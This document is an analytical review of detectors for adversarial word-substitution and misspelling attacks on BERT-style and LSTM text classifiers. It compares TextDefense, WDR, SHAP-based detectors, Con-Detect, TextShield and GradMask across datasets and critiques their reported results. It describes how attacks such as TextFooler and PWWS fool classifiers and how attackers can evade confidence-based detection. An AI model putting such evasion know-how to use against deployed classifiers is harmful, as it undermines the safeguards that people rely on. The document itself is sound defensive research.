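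The first quartile has an AUC of 0.22 in the table, which means that its value is usually lower in adversarial texts than in clean ones. A detector that flagged low values instead of high ones would reach an AUC of 0.78. Shen and colleagues infer from the first quartile's poor result that the low scores have similar distributions in clean and adversarial texts, but similar distributions would give an AUC near 0.5.

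The likely reason is that these statistics use signed scores. An adversarial text has more words with clearly negative scores, as in the altered "No mess" review, and these pull the first quartile down. They also cancel some of the positive scores in the mean, so its AUC of 0.70 may be a poor measure of whether the size of the scores is useful. The comparison lacks the mean of the absolute scores, which would avoid the cancellation and require no extra computation. Without it, the table doesn't show how much of entropy's advantage over the mean comes from the logarithm and how much from dropping the signs.

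Yang and colleagues reached a similar result for images four years earlier. They tried the standard deviation, the median absolute deviation (the median distance of the scores from their median) and the interquartile range, listed in the table as the quartile deviation. All three separated adversarial images from clean ones well. They chose the interquartile range because it was slightly better and extreme values have little influence on it.

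The title of the TextDefense paper has since changed in the same direction, from "entropy" to "dispersion". The 2023 preprint is subtitled "Adversarial Text Detection based on Word Importance Entropy". In March 2025 NESA, a research lab at Zhejiang University, announced that *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* had accepted the paper, with "Word Importance Score Dispersion" replacing "Word Importance Entropy" in the subtitle.

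"Dispersion" avoids the suggestion that the scores are probabilities, but it doesn't describe H exactly either. Dispersion is how far the scores lie from one another, whereas H depends mainly on how far they lie from zero. The text with ten scores of 0.1 has the highest H of the three examples, even though its standard deviation and quartile deviation are both zero. In real adversarial texts, some words score near zero while others have large positive or negative scores, so H and measures of dispersion usually give similar results.

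## How well the entropy score separates clean from adversarial text

Shen and colleagues tested TextDefense mainly on BERT classifiers. They also used an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes text word by word. Their LSTM had no pre-training. Five of their seven datasets have two labels: Amazon product reviews, Yelp business reviews, IMDb film reviews, and two collections of toxic and non-toxic comments, one from Twitter and one from Wikipedia's talk pages (Jigsaw). Of the other two, AG News contains news stories labeled with one of four topics, and Emotion contains tweets labeled with one of six emotions.

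For each dataset, 500 randomly chosen texts were attacked with TextBugger, TextFooler and PWWS, and TextDefense was tested on whether it could tell the adversarial texts from their originals. These samples are fairly small. TextBugger succeeded on about 86% of the Amazon reviews, which leaves at most 430 pairs. With 430 texts of each kind, a standard approximation puts the margin of error for an AUC of 0.97 at about ±0.012.

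For the BERT classifier, the AUC on Amazon reviews averaged 0.97 over the three attacks. Four other language models from 2019 and 2020 (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, ALBERT and BART) had AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on the same dataset. Detection also worked well on AG News, but less well on Emotion, perhaps because labels such as "love" and "joy" are similar. The LSTM on film reviews had the lowest average AUC, 0.81. It also classified the reviews poorly, so its deletion scores probably contained less useful information.

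### Comparison with three earlier detectors

Shen and colleagues compared TextDefense with FGWS, DISP and TextShield-2020, the earlier of the two systems named TextShield. The other three methods replace words in the text, and in this comparison each flagged a text if replacing words changed the classifier's confidence by more than a threshold.

Frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS) replaces rare words with more common synonyms. This works against synonym attacks because they often swap a common word for a rare one. FGWS does little against misspellings, since a non-word has no synonyms.

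DISP uses one BERT model to detect words that look altered and a second to predict the original words from the context. The first model detects misspellings easily, but well-chosen synonyms are harder to detect because they look like ordinary words.

TextShield-2020, which translates adversarial text back into clean text, must be trained on pairs of adversarial and original texts. Shen and colleagues replaced its LSTM with T5, a stronger pre-trained model, and trained it on 10,000 adversarial Amazon reviews generated with TextBugger and TextFooler.

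The AUCs were:

| Dataset | Attack | FGWS | DISP | TextShield-2020 | TextDefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | TextBugger | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Amazon | TextFooler | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Amazon | PWWS | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Yelp | TextBugger | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Yelp | PWWS | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
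| Twitter | TextBugger | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Twitter | TextFooler | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Twitter | PWWS | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

TextShield-2020 outperformed TextDefense on TextBugger's Amazon and Yelp reviews, as expected, since it was trained on TextBugger's output. It also had a slightly higher F1 on TextFooler's Amazon reviews (0.944 against 0.933), although its AUC was lower. It did much worse against PWWS, which was not in its training data. TextDefense did about equally well against all three attacks on Amazon and Yelp. Its scores were lower on Twitter, where some attacks removed the abuse itself and so changed the correct label.

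Tests with other attacks show a similar contrast. TextDefense had an AUC of 0.93 against BAE and 0.97 against a synonym attack called IGA, while TextShield-2020 had 0.65 and 0.72. TextDefense did less well against BERT-Attack, with 0.85. TextShield-2020 scored 0.92 against DeepWordBug and 0.93 against a word-substitution attack by Kuleshov and colleagues, though it had trained on neither, so Shen and colleagues go too far in concluding that it fails on new attacks. DeepWordBug's misspellings resemble TextBugger's, so training on one attack probably helps with others that make similar changes.

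TextDefense far outperforms the other two detectors, but stronger ones were available. The 2023 TextDefense preprint doesn't compare it with RDE or WDR, which both came out in 2022. When Zhu and colleagues ran FGWS, RDE and WDR on the same texts, FGWS had the lowest AUC in all twelve combinations of dataset and attack. Its AUC was about 0.91 against PWWS but 0.70 to 0.72 against BAE. Yoo and colleagues had already found that FGWS does worse against BAE and TF-adj, a version of TextFooler with stricter constraints, because it relies on attackers using rare words.

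Results for the same detector can also vary between papers. For TextFooler attacks on Yelp reviews, FGWS has an AUC of 0.78 in the TextDefense preprint, 0.81 in *ADDMU* and 0.88 in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. Differences in the classifier, sample and detector settings could all contribute.

The comparison above gives TextDefense an AUC of 0.959 for PWWS on Amazon, but the same preprint's table comparing entropy with other statistics gives 0.975, apparently for the same dataset. That difference is about four times as large as entropy's biggest lead over quartile deviation.

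### Unfamiliar texts and borrowed attacks

TextDefense depends on the classifier's own outputs, so it might stop working when the classifier labels unfamiliar texts. To check this, Shen and colleagues used classifiers trained on Amazon, Yelp or IMDb reviews to label reviews from the other two sites. The classifiers were right 89% to 94% of the time, and the AUC of TextDefense ranged from 0.89 to 0.98.

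Detection with the Yelp classifier was better on Amazon reviews (average AUC 0.98) than on Yelp reviews (average AUC 0.96, inferred from the comparison table). Shen and colleagues suggest that the adversarial Amazon texts were closer to the classifier's decision boundary, but they didn't measure this.

The test is fairly easy because all three datasets contain English reviews and the classifier's task is the same for each. The AUC also compares clean and adversarial texts within the new dataset, so it doesn't measure whether the old threshold still works there. If every entropy score doubled on the new dataset, the AUC would stay the same, but false alarms at the old threshold would increase.

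Clean texts that differ more from the training data could cause more false positives. In *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested classifiers on texts from datasets they had not been trained on, including some on entirely different subjects. The classifiers stayed confident for some pairs of training and test datasets but became much less confident for others. When confidence drops, many clean texts would lie close to the decision boundary, where deletion scores tend to be large, and TextDefense might flag them as adversarial.

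Another experiment covers attackers who can't query the classifier as often as they need to. Such an attacker can train a substitute classifier and attack that instead, hoping the resulting texts also fool the real one. Shen and colleagues trained substitutes on Amazon or Yelp reviews that the real classifier hadn't seen. Between 50% and 78% of the adversarial texts also fooled the real classifier. TextDefense detected these with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.94, clearly worse than the 0.95 to 0.98 for direct attacks on the same two datasets.

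A likely reason is that the attack stops when the *substitute* changes its label. The text is then often close to the substitute's decision boundary, but it may be well past the real classifier's. If so, the lower AUC is evidence that TextDefense works better on attacks that stop early. The preprint doesn't report the real classifier's confidence on these texts, which would help test this explanation.

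Shen and colleagues also tested three online sentiment classifiers (Symanto, NLPTown and CardiffNLP) with adversarial texts made to fool other models. Only 13% to 38% of the texts fooled the classifiers, and the AUC for detecting those that did ranged from 0.82 to 0.95. If the researchers again started with 500 reviews, the smallest test had only about 60 adversarial texts, so its AUC is imprecise.

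### Why better-trained classifiers were easier to guard

One would expect a better classifier to be harder to fool. Shen and colleagues found the opposite when they trained BERT classifiers on between 500 and 500,000 reviews, using seven sizes of training set for each of two datasets. The results for the smallest and largest Yelp training sets, averaged over the three attacks, were:

| Training reviews | Accuracy on clean texts | Attack success rate | AUC of TextDefense |
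|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 91.2% | 83.3% | 0.938 |
| 500,000 | 97.6% | 94.7% | 0.973 |

On Amazon, the attack success rate rose from 84.3% to 94.9%. More training data made the classifiers more accurate and easier to attack, but also made the attacks easier to detect. The rise in AUC on Yelp is larger than sampling error would usually produce. However, each training size apparently had only one classifier, so the results don't show how much the AUC would vary with retraining.

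Shen and colleagues conjecture that more training data gives the classifier a more complicated decision boundary, so more texts lie close to it. An attacker then needs only a small change to push a text across, and the changed text stays near the boundary, where TextDefense can detect it.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a Yelp classifier for four passes through its data and tested it at 20 points along the way. They expected its decision boundary to become more complicated as training went on, but they didn't measure how complicated it was or how far the texts were from it. The AUC rose steeply during the first pass and then fluctuated, as did the accuracy on new texts. The researchers infer that the boundary took shape during the first pass and that BERT's pre-training kept it from becoming much more complicated later.

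This result gives the conjecture little support. A steadily rising AUC would have fitted a boundary that kept getting more complicated. The AUC levelled off instead, and the explanation is that the boundary stopped changing much. Accuracy followed the same course as AUC, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a complicated boundary from that of a better classifier.

Another possible explanation is that the classifier becomes more confident about clean texts with more training. A classifier trained on only 500 reviews probably has low confidence on many new ones. As its confidence rises, the deletion scores of clean texts shrink because softmax is nearly flat at high confidence. The scores of adversarial texts don't shrink in the same way if the attack stops as soon as the label changes. Clean and adversarial texts would then become easier to tell apart even if the boundary were no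 more complicated than before.

Chiang and Lee found that, as this explanation requires, their classifiers' confidence was mostly close to 1 on clean texts but varied widely on adversarial ones, down to the lowest value possible for the number of labels. But they didn't vary the amount of training data, so the explanation remains untested. It also doesn't account for the other half of the finding, the higher attack success rates, because greater confidence in clean texts should, if anything, make them harder to attack.

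The comparison of language models also suggests that a classifier doesn't have to be unusually easy to attack for TextDefense to detect attacks on it well. Averaged over the three attacks, DeBERTa had the lowest attack success rate of the four newer models (87%, against 91% to 93%), and detection worked best on it, with an AUC of 0.984.

### Would the classifier's confidence be enough?

If a classifier's predictions on adversarial texts tend to have low confidence, a detector might be able to flag every text whose predicted label has a low probability, without deleting any words. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this test for finding inputs that a classifier has probably mislabelled or that differ from its training data. The test requires one query and no calculation beyond softmax.

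The entropy score also depends on the classifier's confidence. If deleting any word of a text lowers a two-label margin by 0.5, the average entropy score is 0.26 when the margin starts at 0.2, but only 0.01 when it starts at 6. A threshold of 0.05 flags the first text but not the second, but the classifier's confidence separates them just as well, at 0.55 for the first and 0.9975 for the second.

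It is therefore important to know how much TextDefense adds to plain confidence, but the 2023 preprint doesn't make that comparison. Two papers from 2022 tested confidence alone on BERT-style classifiers, with these AUCs:

| Dataset | Attack | Chiang and Lee | *ADDMU* |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | TextFooler | 0.98 | |
| IMDb | PWWS | 0.98 | |
| AG News | TextFooler | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| AG News | BAE | 0.89 | 0.96 |
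| Yelp | TextFooler | | 0.91 |
| Yelp | TextBugger | | 0.90 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | TextFooler | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| SST-2 | BAE | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Confidence alone is a strong detector on IMDb and AG News but much weaker on SST-2. In the *ADDMU* tests, it did better than RDE in most cases when the attacks stopped as soon as the label changed, even though RDE needs access to the classifier's internal features.

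The most direct comparison with TextDefense is on Yelp, where it had an AUC of 0.96 against both TextFooler and TextBugger, about 0.05 higher than confidence alone. This suggests that deleting words improves detection, but the figures come from different classifiers and different samples of reviews, and results for FGWS on Yelp varied by 0.10 between papers. If both methods scored the same texts, TextDefense's advantage could be larger than 0.05 or could disappear.

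*ADDMU* also tests word removal. It makes 100 copies of each text, masks a random 10% to 40% of the words in each copy, and averages how unsure the classifier becomes about its original label. On TextFooler's attacks on AG News, confidence alone already did very well, with an AUC of 0.975, and masking raised this to 0.983. At a false positive rate of 10%, masking increased the share of adversarial texts detected from 95.2% to 98.9%. Unlike TextDefense, this method removes many words at once and doesn't score them individually.

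Confidence would be a poor detector for attacks that don't stop early. Gao and colleagues considered rejecting low-confidence texts as a defence against DeepWordBug and tested this on a spam email classifier. They allowed up to 30 character changes per email, a fairly high limit. About 90% of the adversarial emails received the wrong label with a confidence above 0.9, so the defence would have missed most of them.

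TextDefense's AUC of 0.96 against DeepWordBug looks encouraging by comparison, but the preprint doesn't report the classifier's confidence on those texts. If it was low, the result is weak evidence that TextDefense could have caught the spam emails.

Image research had identified the weakness of confidence tests even earlier. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) explains that adversarial images are often easy to detect if the attacker stops when the wrong label reaches a probability of about 50%. An attacker can instead aim for the probabilities typical of clean images, though this reduced image quality in the paper's experiments.

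The best test of what deletion adds would be to compare clean and adversarial texts that have the same confidence. If the entropy score couldn't separate them, TextDefense would mainly be a computationally intensive way to measure confidence.

Two newer detection papers do not answer this question. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* cites the 2025 journal version of TextDefense, but compares its method only with the 2023 TextShield and a detector that measures how sharply the classifier's loss can rise around a text. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues compared RTD-Guard with six other detectors, but not with TextDefense or plain confidence.

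The results for WDR, which also removes words one at a time, are the closest thing to an independent check on the entropy score. WDR's AUC was between 0.95 and 0.98 on IMDb, Yelp and AG News, which confirms that changes in the classifier's output when words are removed can reveal adversarial texts. But WDR uses a trained model to summarise those changes, so its results don't confirm that the entropy formula summarises them well.

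## Detectors that learn from deletion scores or add them up

TextDefense uses a fixed formula to reduce a text's deletion scores to one number. WDR, short for "word-level differential reaction", passes a list of scores to a trained model. A related detector replaces deletion scores with Shapley values, which average a word's effect over many combinations of the other words. Con-Detect adds up the words' contributions.

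### How WDR works

WDR processes a text in four steps:

1. It runs the classifier on the intact text and notes the predicted label.
2. It replaces one word with an unknown-word token, runs the classifier again, and records the margin left for the original label. It repeats this for every word.
3. It sorts the margins and adds zeros until the list has a fixed length.
4. It passes the list to a trained model, which labels the text clean or adversarial.

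The recorded value is the margin that remains after a word is removed. Despite the name, no step computes how much the removal changes the margin. A negative value means that the classifier switched labels without the word.

For the four words that Mosca and colleagues list from the "tough trash" review, the sorted margins are 3.43, 6.76, 6.85 and 6.88 in the clean version and −3.64, −2.75, 0.79 and 2.43 in the altered one. In the clean version, the label stays "negative" even when "worst", the word with the lowest margin, is removed. In the altered version, the two margins below zero belong to "tough" and "silly", and removing either word restores the original label.

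To get training data, Mosca and colleagues attacked a set of texts, kept one adversarial version of each, and computed the lists for the original and adversarial versions. Their main training set had 3,000 lists from IMDb reviews, half of them computed from versions that PWWS had altered to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They tried six kinds of model on these lists, and the F1 scores ranged only from 0.904 to 0.924, so the performance probably comes mostly from the lists themselves. They chose the best model, XGBoost, which builds small decision trees one after another so that each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Theirs had 29 trees, none more than three decisions deep.

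### Why WDR uses logits

Removing "worst" from the clean review and "absolutely" from the altered one lowers the margin by nearly the same amount (3.47 and 3.23). Their deletion scores are very different (0.030 and 0.295) because softmax flattens at high confidence. WDR uses margins, so it avoids this distortion.

The starting point still matters with margins, however. The two removals leave margins of 3.43 and 0.79, which differ mainly because the reviews started from different margins. If the altered review had started at a margin of 10 and removing "tough" had lowered it by the same amount, a margin of 2.34 would have remained and the label would not have changed.

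A detector can still calculate the margins when a service returns only probabilities. By the softmax formula, the margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the top label's probability to the runner-up's, for any number of labels. Rounding can spoil this calculation. The clean review's probabilities round to 1.00 and 0.00 at two decimals, so their ratio is undefined.

### What the tests found

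Mosca and colleagues trained one detector on the IMDb lists and another on 2,400 lists from AG News. They then tested each in 14 combinations of classifier, dataset and attack, without retraining. The test sets had about 500 texts each, and the scores are averages over 30 random splits of the training data. They set up FGWS, the detector that replaces rare words with common synonyms, on the same training data. Here are some F1 scores for the detector trained on IMDb:

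| Classifier | Dataset | Attack | WDR | FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | IMDb | PWWS | 0.921 | 0.895 |
| DistilBERT | IMDb | TextFooler | 0.942 | 0.860 |
| DistilBERT | IMDb | BAE | 0.880 | 0.656 |
| LSTM | IMDb | PWWS | 0.841 | 0.800 |
| DistilBERT | AG News | PWWS | 0.931 | 0.895 |
| BERT | Yelp | PWWS | 0.894 | 0.912 |
| DistilBERT | Rotten Tomatoes | PWWS | 0.741 | 0.789 |
| DistilBERT | Rotten Tomatoes | BAE | 0.685 | 0.294 |

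The paper reports that WDR beat FGWS in 22 of the 28 combinations and did worse in 5, but its printed scores give 23 wins. WDR's average lead was 0.09, but most of that comes from BAE, whose context-based replacements FGWS handles badly. Without the six BAE combinations, the lead shrinks to 0.03. All five losses were on PWWS attacks, which use the kind of synonym replacement that FGWS suits best.

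WDR transferred well to unfamiliar data. On IMDb reviews attacked with PWWS, the detector trained on news stories reached 0.914, almost matching the 0.921 of the detector trained on IMDb. It can transfer this way because WDR records one margin per word whether the classifier has two labels or four. Transfer to another classifier was sometimes worse. The detector trained on DistilBERT's IMDb margins dropped to 0.84 on an LSTM and on another older type of network, perhaps because a margin of 4 is ordinary for one network and large for another. But the AG News detector lost little or nothing on the same two types of network, so differences in scale can't fully explain the drop.

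XGBoost outputs a probability that the text is adversarial, and WDR normally flags the text if that probability is above 0.5. An operator who worries more about missed attacks than false alarms can lower this threshold. On IMDb, lowering it to 0.15 raised the true positive rate from 95.2% to 98.4%, but also raised the false positive rate from 10.5% to 17.7%.

Other researchers, including Zhu and colleagues (2026), have confirmed that WDR works well. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, also reran it, including on misspellings, which it was not designed for. With a BERT classifier on AG News, its F1 was 0.96 against PWWS and 0.97 against TextFooler. It did somewhat worse against the attacks that misspell words but still detected them well, with an F1 of 0.93 against TextBugger and 0.90 against DeepWordBug.

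### Which scores the detector relies on

A trained detector may learn patterns its designers did not intend. To check for this, Mosca and colleagues applied SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a model's output, to the XGBoost detector. The first three positions in the sorted list had the most influence, and negative values pushed the prediction towards "adversarial". They conclude that only a few scores are highly informative, because replacing two or three words is usually enough to change the label.

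What this means depends on the sorting order, which is ambiguous because the paper only calls the first score the "largest". If that means the largest change, the first positions hold the smallest margins, which belong to the most influential words, and the conclusion makes sense. If it means the largest margin, the first positions hold words whose removal changes almost nothing. Their margins would nearly equal that of the intact text, so the detector would mostly measure the classifier's confidence. The negative values favour the first reading, since a long text would rarely have a negative number among its three largest margins. Zhang and colleagues, who borrowed the idea for their own detector, also put the smallest margin first.

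Even on the first reading, the finding doesn't show that the other scores are uninformative. If many words in an adversarial text have low margins, as TextDefense assumes, the three lowest will be low too. A tree-based model can then classify the text using only those three, because the rest are redundant. SHAP also doesn't show whether the influential positions belong to words the attacker replaced.

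### Averaging over combinations of words

WDR and TextDefense both remove one word while leaving all the others in place, so redundant words can hide one another's influence. Shapley values, which come from game theory, address this problem. They were devised to divide a reward fairly among players who contributed to it. Here the players are the words and the reward is the classifier's output. The Shapley value of word i in a text of n words is

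φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

where S runs over every possible set of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and f is the classifier's output when only those words are present. The weights make this equivalent to adding the words in every possible order and averaging how much the output changes when word i arrives.

Shapley values help with the invented review from earlier, in which "superb" and "brilliant" each had a deletion score of only 0.018. Confidence is 0.5 with neither word, 0.982 with one and 0.9997 with both. A word therefore adds 0.482 if it comes first and 0.018 if it comes second, and its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The two words' values add up to the full rise in confidence, 0.50.

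Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, used SHAP values as the input to a detector, whereas the WDR paper used SHAP to explain a finished detector. Calculating these values exactly for a 100-word text would involve more than 10^29 sets of words for each word, so they used DeepSHAP, an approximation tailored to neural networks. They describe the detector as independent of the type of classifier, but DeepSHAP works through the network's layers, so this version needs white-box access.

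They cut or padded every text to 100 words and computed a value for each word and each label. A two-label classifier therefore produces 200 numbers per text and AG News produces 400. The numbers stay in the order of the text. For each dataset, they trained a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine on 80% of the examples and tested them on the rest. The best F1 scores were:

| Dataset | Clean and adversarial texts | Best F1 |
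|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 3,580 | 0.96 |
| Yelp | 940 | 0.94 |
| AG News | 100,000 | 0.91 |
| SST-2 | 3,162 | 0.77 |

Elsewhere the paper gives 0.94 for IMDb. The Yelp result is based on fewer than 200 test texts. All the texts came from one attack, PWWS, on one type of classifier, an LSTM that reads text in both directions, so the results don't cover BERT-style classifiers or other attacks. The scores are well above the published FGWS scores of 0.77 on IMDb and 0.63 on SST-2, though those come from separate experiments.

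A two-dimensional map of the AG News values helps explain why simple models did so well. The clean texts form four clusters, one per topic, while most adversarial texts fall into one separate cluster whatever their original topic.

The detector transferred much worse than WDR. Its F1 was 0.56 when trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2, and 0.42 in the other direction. Random guessing would give about 0.5. Training on Yelp worked better, with an F1 of 0.71 on IMDb and 0.66 on SST-2. One likely reason for the poor transfer is that the detector's input keeps the words in order, so a model can learn that the 12th number matters in one dataset, which is of little use in another. WDR prevents this by sorting its input. The experiments on the two detectors also differ in classifier and training data, so they don't isolate the effect of sorting.

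### Why short texts are difficult

WDR performed worst on Rotten Tomatoes, where its F1 ranged from 0.685 to 0.758, depending on the attack and the training data. Mosca and colleagues point out that the reviews are short, so a clean one may contain only a few words that matter to the label, like an adversarial text.

In the invented review "a gripping film from start to finish", "gripping" is the only word of praise, and the classifier might well switch to "negative" without it. The margin would then be as low as it was when "tough" was deleted from the altered review. In a 200-word review, other praise would usually keep the label from changing.

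False alarms increased while the true positive rate held up, as we would expect if this explanation is right. The detector trained on IMDb still caught 82% to 90% of the adversarial Rotten Tomatoes reviews, but its F1 scores imply that it also flagged about a third to two-thirds of the clean ones, depending on the attack and on how the researchers averaged F1.

A second possible cause is that the detector was trained on long reviews, so a short list padded with zeros was unlike its training data. But retraining doesn't seem to solve the problem. The Shapley-value detector reached only 0.77 on SST-2, whose texts average 20 words, even after training on SST-2. Zhang and colleagues compared four detectors, and all four did worse on SST-2 than on AG News for every classifier and attack tested. WDR's F1 was 0.70 to 0.81 on SST-2 and 0.89 to 0.97 on AG News.

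Length is only one factor, though. AG News stories average 43 words and IMDb reviews 215, yet WDR did no better on IMDb in those tests. News stories may be easier because many of their words point to the topic. A sports story can lose "goal" and still mention a team, a league and a score. Detection seems to depend on how much evidence for the label remains after one word is deleted, and short reviews often have little left.

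The same problem should affect TextDefense, but its lower AUC on tweets is hard to interpret because some of those attacks changed the correct label. It also performed poorly on the longer Jigsaw comments, which average 71 words. At the threshold Shen and colleagues recommend for this dataset, it flagged 22% of the clean comments and caught 83% of the adversarial ones. In both datasets, a single abusive word can decide the label of a clean text.

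### Adding up the contributions

WDR and the Shapley-value detector both need hundreds or thousands of adversarial examples for training. Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2023) propose *Con-Detect*, a detector that needs none. They observe that attackers change a text as little as possible, which makes an attack hard for people to notice, but argue that this also leaves a statistical trace in how much the words contribute to the classifier's output. Con-Detect combines these contributions into a cumulative score, the CF-score, which is generally higher for adversarial texts than for clean ones. An operator can add the detector to an existing classifier without retraining it.

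The argument resembles the one for TextDefense: near the decision boundary, many words make moderate contributions, and these add up to a high total.

A total is only useful if the contributions don't cancel out, which adding their absolute values prevents. With their signs kept, Shapley values always add up to the classifier's output minus a baseline, the average output over the dataset, so their total would give a detector no information beyond the classifier's confidence. In one review that Huber and colleagues print, the baseline is 0.48 and the output for "positive" is 0.01, so the contributions must add up to −0.47.

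Hassan and colleagues tested Con-Detect against TextBugger, TextFooler and PWWS. They used five types of classifier, from simple networks to BERT, and three tasks: film reviews, fake news and news topics. Con-Detect cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0% in the best case and to about 70% in the worst. That range covers both attackers who know about the detector and attackers who don't, so the worst result against those who don't may be lower than 70%. The success rate also has to be weighed against false alarms, since a detector that flagged every text would also cut it to 0%.

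### What a list, a sum and an entropy score keep

The three summaries keep different amounts of information about the words. In this table, the sum is a plain total of absolute deletion scores and the entropy score is the average per word:

| | WDR's sorted list | Sum | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which word had which score | discarded | discarded | discarded |
| Whether removing a word changes the label | kept | discarded | discarded |
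| The classifier's initial confidence | nearly kept | discarded | discarded |
| How evenly the effects are spread | kept | discarded | partly kept |
| Adversarial examples needed | thousands, for training | none, or a few for a threshold | about 100, for a threshold |

The list nearly keeps the initial confidence because most words hardly matter, so their margins are close to that of the intact text.

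The second row can make a difference. Suppose that deleting a word lowers a two-label classifier's confidence from 0.55 to 0.45 in one text and from 0.95 to 0.85 in another. The deletion score is 0.10 in both texts, so the word adds the same amount to the sum in each, and the same amount to the entropy score. But the deletion changes the label only in the first text. The word's entry in WDR's list is −0.20 for the first text and 1.73 for the second.

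A sum also ignores how the effects are spread across words, so ten moderate scores can give the same total as one decisive word. The entropy score distinguishes these cases, but a word with a score near 1 adds little to it, even though that word would stand out in a list of the scores.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that a detector can do without the words' positions. They trained models on lists of margins with and without sorting. They computed the margins after a language model had filled each gap, so this wasn't a test of WDR itself. On IMDb reviews with a BERT classifier, sorting raised the average F1 of a small neural network from 0.86 to 0.94 and that of XGBoost from 0.93 to 0.95. On SST-2, it made a difference of less than 0.01. Sorting adds no information, although Zhang and colleagues credit the gain to extra information about order. It removes the words' positions,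 so the model doesn't have to learn the same pattern separately at hundreds of positions. That would also explain why long texts benefit most.

The other experiment suggests that a weighted sum loses too much information. On AG News, Huber and colleagues compared a support vector machine that could only weigh and add the Shapley values with one that could also respond to combinations of them. The first had an F1 of 0.67 and the second 0.90. However, the values kept their signs, so a sum of absolute values might do better.

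None of these papers compares WDR, Con-Detect and TextDefense on the same texts. The closest comparison is between WDR and TextDefense, which were both tested on Yelp reviews with BERT classifiers. Against TextFooler, WDR had an F1 of 0.96 and TextDefense 0.92. Against PWWS, WDR had 0.89 and TextDefense 0.91. The classifiers and samples differed, and WDR was trained on film reviews, while TextDefense used the threshold that gave the best F1. WDR's fuller list of deletion scores may therefore give it an advantage that these figures don't show, but they give no reason to think the advantage is large on long reviews.

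## Gradients, masking and out-of-place words

Scoring words by deletion takes one query per word. An operator with access to the classifier's internals can score all the words at once using gradients. The 2023 TextShield feeds these scores to a trained detector, while GradMask and GPS use them to pick a few words to mask. RTD-Guard also masks a few words, but picks the ones that look out of place.

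### Importance from a gradient

A word's gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the vector that represents the word. Moon, Joty and Chi (2022), in *GradMask*, define the importance of word t as the length of its gradient vector:

I_t = ‖∂L/∂e_t‖, where L = −log F_y(text)

Here e_t is the word's vector, y is the predicted label and L is the loss, which is zero when the classifier gives y a probability of 1. One backward pass gives I_t for every word.

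Deletion shows the effect of removing a whole word, while the gradient shows the effect of a tiny change to the word's vector. The gradient's length is also never negative, so it can't show whether a word supports or opposes the label.

Gradient importance depends on confidence, as deletion scores do. With two labels, the formula becomes

I_t = (1 − p) × ‖∂m/∂e_t‖,

where p is the confidence and m the margin. The factor 1 − p is 0.45 at a margin of 0.2 but only 0.0025 at a margin of 6, so a word with the same effect on the margin scores about 180 times higher in the first case. But the factor is the same for every word in a text, so it changes the size of the scores and not their ranking.

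*TextShield* (2023) uses the sizes of the gradients, because an attack guided by gradients should change the words with the largest gradients most. This motivates the method but doesn't prove that it should work, because the argument is about the original text and its true label, and the detector has neither. TextFooler and PWWS, two of the attacks in the tests, don't use gradients.

TextShield computes importance in four ways:

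- The plain gradient of the confidence.
- Guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive slopes.
- Layerwise relevance propagation, which compares the input with a neutral one.
- Integrated gradients, which average the slopes along a path from an all-zero vector to the word's real vector.

Each set of scores goes to its own LSTM, and a final layer combines the four outputs. The training data contain 2,000 adversarial texts per label and as many clean ones, but none of the adversarial texts come from the attack used for testing.

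With BERT classifiers on AG News, IMDb and Yelp, TextShield's F1 ranged from 0.90 to 0.98. It was higher than WDR's in all 12 combinations of dataset and attack, by an average of 0.03. However, the WDR scores come from the WDR paper, so the two detectors may have been tested on different texts. TextShield did worse on attacks that swap letters for look-alikes (0.85) and on sentence-level attacks (0.77 to 0.81).

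TextShield also tries to repair flagged texts by replacing words that have large gradients with common synonyms. For IMDb reviews attacked with TextFooler, this raised a BERT classifier's accuracy from 28.0% to 86.5%, while accuracy on clean reviews fell from 92.3% to 88.3%. In a separate comparison, accuracy on adversarial texts was 7 to 11 points lower when rare words were replaced instead, which suggests that large gradients often point to altered words.

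### Masking the most important words

GradMask doesn't train a detector. It works in four steps:

1. It computes the gradient importance of every token for the predicted label.
2. It replaces the one to three most important tokens with mask tokens, all at once.
3. It runs the classifier again and squares the change in confidence in the original label.
4. It flags the text if the result is above a threshold.

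Moon and colleagues reason that an attacker chooses words carefully, so removing those words should weaken support for the wrong label. In a clean text, the remaining words should make up for a few missing ones. When they masked three tokens in IMDb reviews, the squared change averaged 0.60 for adversarial texts and 0.04 for clean ones.

They also compared GradMask with plain confidence. These are the results for PWWS attacks on RoBERTa:

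| Dataset | AUC, confidence | AUC, GradMask | Clean texts flagged, confidence | Clean texts flagged, GradMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.92 | 0.95 | 34% | 9% |
| AG News | 0.94 | 0.96 | 25% | 9% |
| SST-2 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 59% | 39% |

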